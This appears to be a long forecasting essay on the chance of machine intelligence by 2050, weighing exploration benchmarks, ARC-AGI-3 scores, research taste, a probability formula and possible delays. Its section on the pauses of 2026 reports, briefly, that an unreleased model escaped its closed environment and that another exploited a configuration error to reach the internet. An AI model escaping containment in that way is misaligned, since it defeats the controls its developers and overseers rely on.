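Training a language model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to store the text in fewer bits, so the model makes plenty of what Schmidhuber calls compression progress. But it doesn't choose what to read, and its developers don't reward it for finding subjects it would learn more from.

Early studies found that language models explored poorly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The models settled too soon on whichever machine had paid best so far, and left up to 55% of the machines untried. Their reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but even then they often chose the machine that had paid best so far. Exploration improved when the researchers trained the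 models with an added intrinsic reward, a simple bonus for trying something new.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared models with people in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine things like water and earth to make new things. Most models discovered less than people did, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, discovered more. People tended to pick combinations likely to lead to further combinations, while the weaker models mostly picked ones whose results were uncertain. The game is popular, though, so its recipes may have been in the models' training data.

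Asking for missing information is easier to test. *QuestBench*, by Li, Kim and Wang (2025), consists of problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact, and the model has to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly about 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They chose the wrong question even on some problems they could solve when they had all the facts.

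None of these studies let the model choose its own subject. Szeider (2025) did so in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six leading models 18 times in total with a memory and no task. Some models planned and carried out projects, others ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature. But some models did the same kind of thing in every run, and 18 runs can't show whether any of them would choose a question that an expert thought worth answering.

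All of these models are now old. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes must have explored much better than Gemma 2, and ARC-AGI-3 allows a more up-to-date comparison with people.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a set of 135 small puzzle games, each played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried not to make them resemble existing games.

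If people typically finish a level in *h* moves and the machine takes *a* moves, the machine scores about (*h*/*a*)² on that level, and later levels count for more. Taking twice as many moves as people earns 25% and taking ten times as many earns 1%, so machines that try everything do badly. In a trial contest in 2025, the winning program learned which actions were likely to change the picture, which is much like being rewarded for novelty, and it scored only 12.58%.

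The human baseline comes from members of the public in San Francisco, ten for each game. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. For each level, h is roughly the median number of moves among players who completed it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, h at launch was the second-best result of the ten, so the present baseline is easier to match.

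No leading model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a provider adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it decides to write down. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the difference in scores is due mostly to memory. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when set to do no extra reasoning.

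OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with comparable settings, against 7.8% in the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold gain, so the 38.3% and 7.8% may come from different sets of games. News reports that set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% were comparing two different tests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits of its own coverage.

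The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions. The adapter score is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also cost much more than the human players, at roughly \$340 a game. The foundation paid them about \$13 for each game they tried, plus \$5 if they finished it. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a later model scored 100%.

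Practice may explain some of this progress. Developers could study the 25 public games and train models on others like them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. These results suggest that Opus 5 was trained on similar games, but they can't show how Anthropic trained it, and they may not apply to Astra.

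Even without that doubt, the games test only part of creative curiosity. Every model receives the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to discover what counts as winning but doesn't have to decide whether the game is worth playing. Each game has a fixed solution that its designer knows, and a player who finds it gets confirmation within minutes. ARC Prize makes much the same point about the games' closed-ended goals. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, recommends harder tests of experimentation and recovery from mistakes, but the designers of those tests would still know the answers.

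Astra's result refutes one strong form of the sceptic's argument. It shows that, without instructions, a machine can investigate a small, unfamiliar world with fixed rules as efficiently as an ordinary person.

### Learning between sessions, and daydreaming

Most language models' parameters stay the same once their developers finish training them, though a model can read notes from earlier conversations. Schmidhuber's formula would always give such a model zero reward through its parameters, because the old and new methods are identical. Notes can partly make up for this, since a useful note can make later observations easier to predict. But notes don't make the model better at thinking about a problem, as a year of working on it does for a person.

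In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggests two possible reasons for language models' lack of breakthroughs up to 2025. He compares the models to people who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced anything strikingly new. He also points out that people's minds keep working when they are idle and sometimes connect two things they had no reason to consider together, whereas a language model does nothing until somebody prompts it.

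He proposes a background process to fill the gap. A program picks two stored ideas at random and prompts a model to find a surprising connection between them. A second prompt requests a score from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program stores the best results, which can be used in later combinations.

Branwen worries most about the cost, since nearly all of the combinations would be worthless. He guesses that daydreaming might use up to 20 times as much computation as ordinary work, and that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task. Few customers would pay that, but a laboratory might, and it could then train cheaper models on the discoveries.

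The judging looks like a bigger obstacle than the cost. Trying all 50 million pairs from a store of 10,000 ideas would cost \$500,000 at one cent each, which a large AI company could easily afford. Suppose that one pair in a million leads to something valuable, and that the critic accepts all of these but also one worthless result in a thousand. The program would then store 50 good ideas and about 50,000 bad ones. Even if the original 10,000 were all sound, only a sixth of the enlarged store would be sound, and fewer than 3% of the pairs drawn from it in the second round would contain two sound ideas. A real critic might well make more mistakes than this, given how poorly models have judged untried ideas so far.

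Branwen's starting point no longer holds, because language models produced important results in 2026, and their developers have not described any use of daydreaming. For most of those results, a person had set the problem. Daydreaming is proposed as a way to find problems nobody has set, but no published trial has yet shown that it produces good ones.

### Questions whose worth shows only years later

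The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* poses a small version of a researcher's dilemma. It has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The final room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. The agent built by Burda and colleagues got an immediate reward for opening the easy doors, and it hardly ever saved enough keys.

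Part of the reason is that such agents discount delayed rewards. Burda and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. With a factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away would still count for 37%, but the agent did worse when they used that factor for the curiosity reward.

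Delay matters less when a system can estimate outcomes early. AlphaGo could tell a strong position from a weak one without finishing the game because it had learned from many finished games. A system with research taste would similarly estimate a question's eventual worth from how it looks today, but systems lack a reward from which to learn that taste. If it takes ten years to find out whether a question was good, a system that started asking questions in 2027 would have the results of only two rounds by 2050.

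A developer could, however, use the history of science to train a model, showing it thousands of past questions and rewarding it for predicting which ones paid off. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried a modest version in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers and asked which had performed better. After training on 6,000 pairs, their system chose correctly about 77% of the time on newer pairs that its base model could not have read about. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, which did not have this training, also did no better than guessing, so the system had learned something from the past results.

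This was a narrow kind of taste. The system predicted which method would get a higher score on a known test, and the answer was available within months. Predicting the worth of a question over decades raises further difficulties:

- **Citations measure attention.** They are the obvious substitute for a question's worth, but a system rewarded for predicting them could learn what is fashionable. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that papers making very unusual combinations of earlier work received fewer citations in their first few years but were more likely to become highly cited later. Training on early citations would teach a system to avoid the boldest work.
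- **Nobody knows what came of the questions that people ignored.** Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas attracted little notice for 34 years. The records contain his case because others eventually repeated the work. They can't contain the cases that nobody rediscovered.
- **A modern model already knows how the past turned out.** As in Hassabis's test, its training text would have to stop before the questions were settled.

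The last difficulty looks solvable. Far more digital text survives from before 2006 than from before 1911, and 20 years is long enough to see what became of many questions. A developer could train a model on text up to 2006, reward it for correctly ranking questions from the 1980s and 1990s whose results were known by then, and test whether it can identify which questions from 2006 turned out to matter. That would be a much better test of research taste than the opinions of reviewers who have seen only a proposal.

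People, too, must learn their research taste largely from records. A scientist who finishes two projects a year for thirty years sees how 60 questions turned out, far too few for any present training method. The rest of the scientist's taste comes from reading, from teachers and from watching colleagues succeed and fail. If that is enough for a competent researcher, a machine should not need to wait decades for its own results, though it may have to learn from each example much more efficiently than present models do. The records are less likely to teach the taste of someone like Mendel, since they contain so few such people, but machine intelligence requires only the judgement of a skilled researcher.

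## Combining the arguments, with allowance for delay

A forecaster needs a rule for combining views about methods, ideas and speed into a single probability, and the choice of rule can change the answer a great deal. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of requirements tends to give a very low number, while adding up the probabilities of separate routes to machine intelligence gives a higher one.

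### Multiplying a chain of steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that cheap machines would do nearly all human work by 2043. They also applied the same steps to 2100. The table shows the product of their figures within each of three groups.

| Group | Steps (chance by 2043, then by 2100) | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms (60%, 85%); learning faster than people do (40%, no longer needed) | 24% | 85% |
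| Hardware | Low running costs (16%, 75%); robots (60%, 90%); enough chips and power (46%, 99%) | 4.4% | 67% |
| No disruption | From regulation (70%, 90%), AI itself (90%, 95%), war (70%, 90%), pandemics (90%, 95%) or depressions (95%, 98%) | 38% | 72% |
| All ten | | 0.4% | 41% |

When estimating the probability of each step, people often forget to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of Nate Silver, an election forecaster who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump an even chance at each. But a candidate who has cleared five is probably a strong one, so his chance at the sixth should be well above one half.

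Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. Now suppose progress in AI is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten succeeding is (0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰)/2, or 31%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they raised their figure for chips and power to allow for this problem, but their working suggests they did not raise it enough. They considered seven equally likely levels of demand, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. They put the chance of meeting demand at 98%, 98%, 86%, 34% and 3% for the first five levels and at almost nothing for the top two, which averages 46%. But this step already assumes that a machine costs less than \$25 an hour to run. A machine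 that cheap can't need many chips, so the highest levels of demand should be very unlikely. Without the top three levels, the average is 79%.

Both steps depend on how much computation a machine needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If Carlsmith is right and machines can match the brain's efficiency, a single H100 chip would be enough, and both steps would be nearly certain. Setting their probabilities to 95% and 98% raises the product of all the steps from 0.4% to about 5%.

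A chain can also leave out alternative routes. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance that at least one works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover any route. That is fair for the first step, which any suitable algorithm would satisfy, but less so for the second, which requires machines to learn faster than people. They included that requirement because they expected the algorithms to arrive late, leaving only a few years for training. If the algorithms arrive in 2030, slower learning might be enough.

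"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps. Machine intelligence doesn't require fast learning or the three hardware steps, and without those four the chain gives 23% by 2043 and 61% by 2100. A straight line between these puts the chance by 2050 at about 28%.

### Two routes instead of one chain

A shorter calculation allows for two routes, one through present methods and one through ideas that nobody has had yet:

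P = [qa + (1 − q)b](1 − d).

- q is the chance that present methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough.
- a is the chance that machine intelligence arrives by 2050 if they are.
- b is the chance that, if they are not, somebody finds what is missing and develops it by 2050.
- d is the share of these arrivals that war, regulation or some other interruption would push past 2050.

Limits on chips and electricity belong in a and b, so they should not count again in d.

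The inputs that follow are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose that q is 0.4 and a is 0.9. Out of 100 possible futures, present methods are enough in 40, and machine intelligence arrives in time in 36 of those. The other 60 need a new idea. To estimate how many get one in time, treat the idea as an event that could happen in any year with the same probability. If such ideas come once every T years on average and take L years to develop, then one has to turn up within the first 24 − L years, and

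b = 1 − e^(−(24 − L)/T).

If one sufficient idea arrives every 20 years on average and takes eight years to develop, b is 1 − e^(−16/20), or 55%. That adds 33 futures, for a total of 69. If delay removes 15% of them, 59 remain, so P is about 0.59.

A more sceptical person might set q at 0.1 and expect a sufficient idea only once in 40 years. Then b is 33%, and P is about 0.33 with the same a and d. The two people could agree about everything that has happened in AI so far and disagree only about what is missing and how hard it is to find.

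The field's history is some evidence about T. If sufficient ideas had always come once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 70 years would be 3%. But the field used to be tiny. If it has grown by 11% a year, as its published papers suggest, all the work since 1956 amounts to about ten years of work at today's level. If today's level of work produces a sufficient idea every 20 years on average, the chance of finding none in ten years is about 60%, so that optimistic rate is compatible with the record. This assumes that each paper is as likely as any other to contain the idea. If the easier ideas have already been found, as Davidson's method assumes, the past failures are stronger evidence against the optimistic rate.

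The eight-year development time is also a guess. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and models built on it were settling famous mathematical problems nine years later. If development takes 15 years instead of eight, P in the first example falls from 59% to 49%.

Whether one idea is enough matters more. If researchers need two, and can't look for the second until they have the first, b falls from 55% to 19% and P to 40%. This is the sceptic's best use of the formula because it needs only a modest assumption, for example that learning from experience and judging research are separate problems that people have to solve in order.

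Someone who is very unsure of T should average the values of b, not the values of T. Suppose ideas might come every five years or every 100, with equal probability. The average wait is 52.5 years, and using that figure would give a b of 26%. But b is 96% in the first case and 15% in the second, so the correct figure is their average, 55%. So deep uncertainty about how hard the missing idea is to find doesn't justify a low forecast.

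### The break-even line

P is exactly one half when

q = (0.5/(1 − d) − b)/(a − b).

The next table gives this break-even value of q when a = 0.9 and development takes eight years. A higher q implies a probability above one half that machine intelligence will arrive by 2050.

| A sufficient idea comes every | b | q needed if d = 0 | q needed if d = 0.15 | q needed if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
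| 10 years | 80% | None | None | None |
| 20 years | 55% | None | 11% | 47% |
| 40 years | 33% | 30% | 45% | 67% |
| 80 years | 18% | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Never in time | 0% | 56% | 65% | 79% |

"None" means that new ideas alone bring the chance above one half. With d at 0.15, that happens if a sufficient idea comes at least once every 18 years. Someone who expects no new idea in time has to be about 65% confident that present methods are enough for the chance to reach one half. If d is above 0.44, the chance stays below one half even if present methods are certain to be enough.

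### A year or two against a generation

A delay keeps machine intelligence from arriving by 2050 only if it is longer than the time between when machine intelligence would otherwise have arrived and 2050. The table applies delays to the first example, which gives 69% before allowing for delay. It assumes that if present methods are enough, they have the same chance of succeeding each year, about 9%.

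| Delay, starting now | Chance by 2050 | Implied d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0 |
| One year | 67% | 3% |
| Two years | 65% | 5% |
| Ten years without training large models, while the search for ideas continues | 63% | 9% |
| Ten years without any progress | 45% | 35% |
| Prevention until after 2050 | 0% | 100% |

The two ten-year rows differ so much because an idea from 2030 could go undeveloped until 2037 and still be ready by 2045. The 63% is too optimistic, since researchers usually test new ideas by training models. A real ten-year pause would probably give a figure between the two.

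### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from the closed system it was running in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July incident involving Hugging Face and to early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

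OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) said that new safety requirements were slowing the company's releases and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

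Anthropic's delay was longer. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company put off the text-prediction stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for AI development to slow down but describes stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable".

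Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released new models in the same month. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

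Even a genuine six-week delay to one stage of training barely slows research, because staff can keep working on everything else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland belongs to AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and his figures come from its model of AI speeding up AI research. He estimates that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic keeps to it, would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone that automation by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and a forecaster who doubts that AI research will soon accelerate has little reason to trust them. But even if they were ten times too low, the measures companies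 have taken would cause less than a year of delay.

Competition limits how long one company or country can hold back. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American slowdown lasted longer than that, a Chinese company could take the lead, and machine intelligence would still exist by 2050. A one-sided pause therefore affects d much less than its length suggests.

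### Law

A binding agreement could cause a much longer delay. Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, probably under a deal between the United States and China. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal under which, for about ten years, chipmakers would make only chips that run existing models and none that can train new ones. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, which would make such a rule easier to enforce than one about software.

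Others want a permanent ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to act before another serious incident. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A strict ban would probably cover machine intelligence too, even though that only requires matching skilled people, because AI abilities are so uneven that a system able to do nearly all intellectual work would probably far exceed people at much of it.

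Nautilus found that by late November the governments of the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation. Public opinion could change their positions. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

Forecasters expect governments to intervene, but mostly in ways that would not affect the claim. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but a system kept off the market would still exist. In June the US government took a partial step in this direction when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on sale.

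A disaster might lead to stronger laws. The same experts give a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If that happens, they think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, so the chance of such an event by 2035 is about 31%. But few accidents of that size have led to a worldwide ban on a technology.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give human cloning, heritable gene editing and biological weapons as examples of technologies that people have largely held back. They also mention nuclear power, which stalled in some countries while others kept building reactors. AI resembles nuclear power more than cloning, because it is already profitable and governments want it for their armed forces. Since one laboratory would be enough to build machine intelligence, a ban would have to hold in every country that could build it.

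### War and other disasters

A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 21% chance of happening at least once in 24 years, since 1 − 0.99²⁴ is 0.21. The value of d is smaller, because a war in 2045 can't prevent something that arrived in 2035. In the first example, in the futures where machine intelligence arrives by 2050, it takes about 11 years on average. A 1% yearly risk over 11 years removes about 10% of those futures if every such disaster stops progress until after 2050, and fewer otherwise.

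Most delays would not last that long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war derails progress at 30%, largely because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. Rebuilding them elsewhere would take years. But their deadline was 2043, and they expected any success to come in the last five years before it, so even a short interruption would push AGI past the deadline. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially. Their own figure for war falls to 10% when the deadline is 2100.

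They treat economic depressions in a similar way. In the past 200 years or so, there has been one depression severe enough to slow technology, which suggests a 10% chance of another in the next 20. They guess that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. In the United States, patent applications fell by more than 40% during the Great Depression and didn't recover until the 1960s, though people kept inventing things.

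The worst catastrophes probably add little to d. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it progresses rapidly by 2030, and a 1% chance if progress is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI already matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work, so machine intelligence would probably exist before the catastrophe.

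Forecasts that combine AI and war are hard to interpret. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) shows a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. This is compatible with a chance of no AGI by 2050 of about 7% if a world without AGI has a 30% chance of such a conflict, or 50% if the chance of conflict is 90%.

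### Putting a number on d

Suppose that ordinary pauses, safety rules and shortages after minor crises add up to a two-year delay, which removes 5% of the probability. Suppose also that a worldwide ban lasting past 2050 has a 5% chance, and that half of the disasters in the 1% example would stop progress for that long, which removes another 5%. Together these leave 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, of the probability, so d is about 14%, close to the 15% in the examples. The chance of a ban is the least certain of the three estimates.

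The formula assumes that delay is equally likely on both routes, which is a smaller version of the mistake people make with long chains. If present methods are enough, machine intelligence may arrive before governments can agree on anything, whereas they will have had much more time if it takes until the 2040s. In the first example, setting d at 5% for the first route and 25% for the second still gives 59%, so the assumption makes little difference there.

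The expert panel's rough 40% already allows for delay, because its members were estimating whether AGI would exist, whatever the cause. Multiplying it by 1 − d would therefore count the same risks twice. The HLMI figures assume undisrupted science, so they need a reduction, but only for the kinds of delay that this assumption excludes.

If the other two reductions are 5% each, a lasting worldwide ban would need about a 20% chance to lower the probability in the first example to one half. A forecaster who thinks governments are that likely to agree on a ban and enforce it for a generation can put the chance of machine intelligence by 2050 below one half without doubting that machines could become original.
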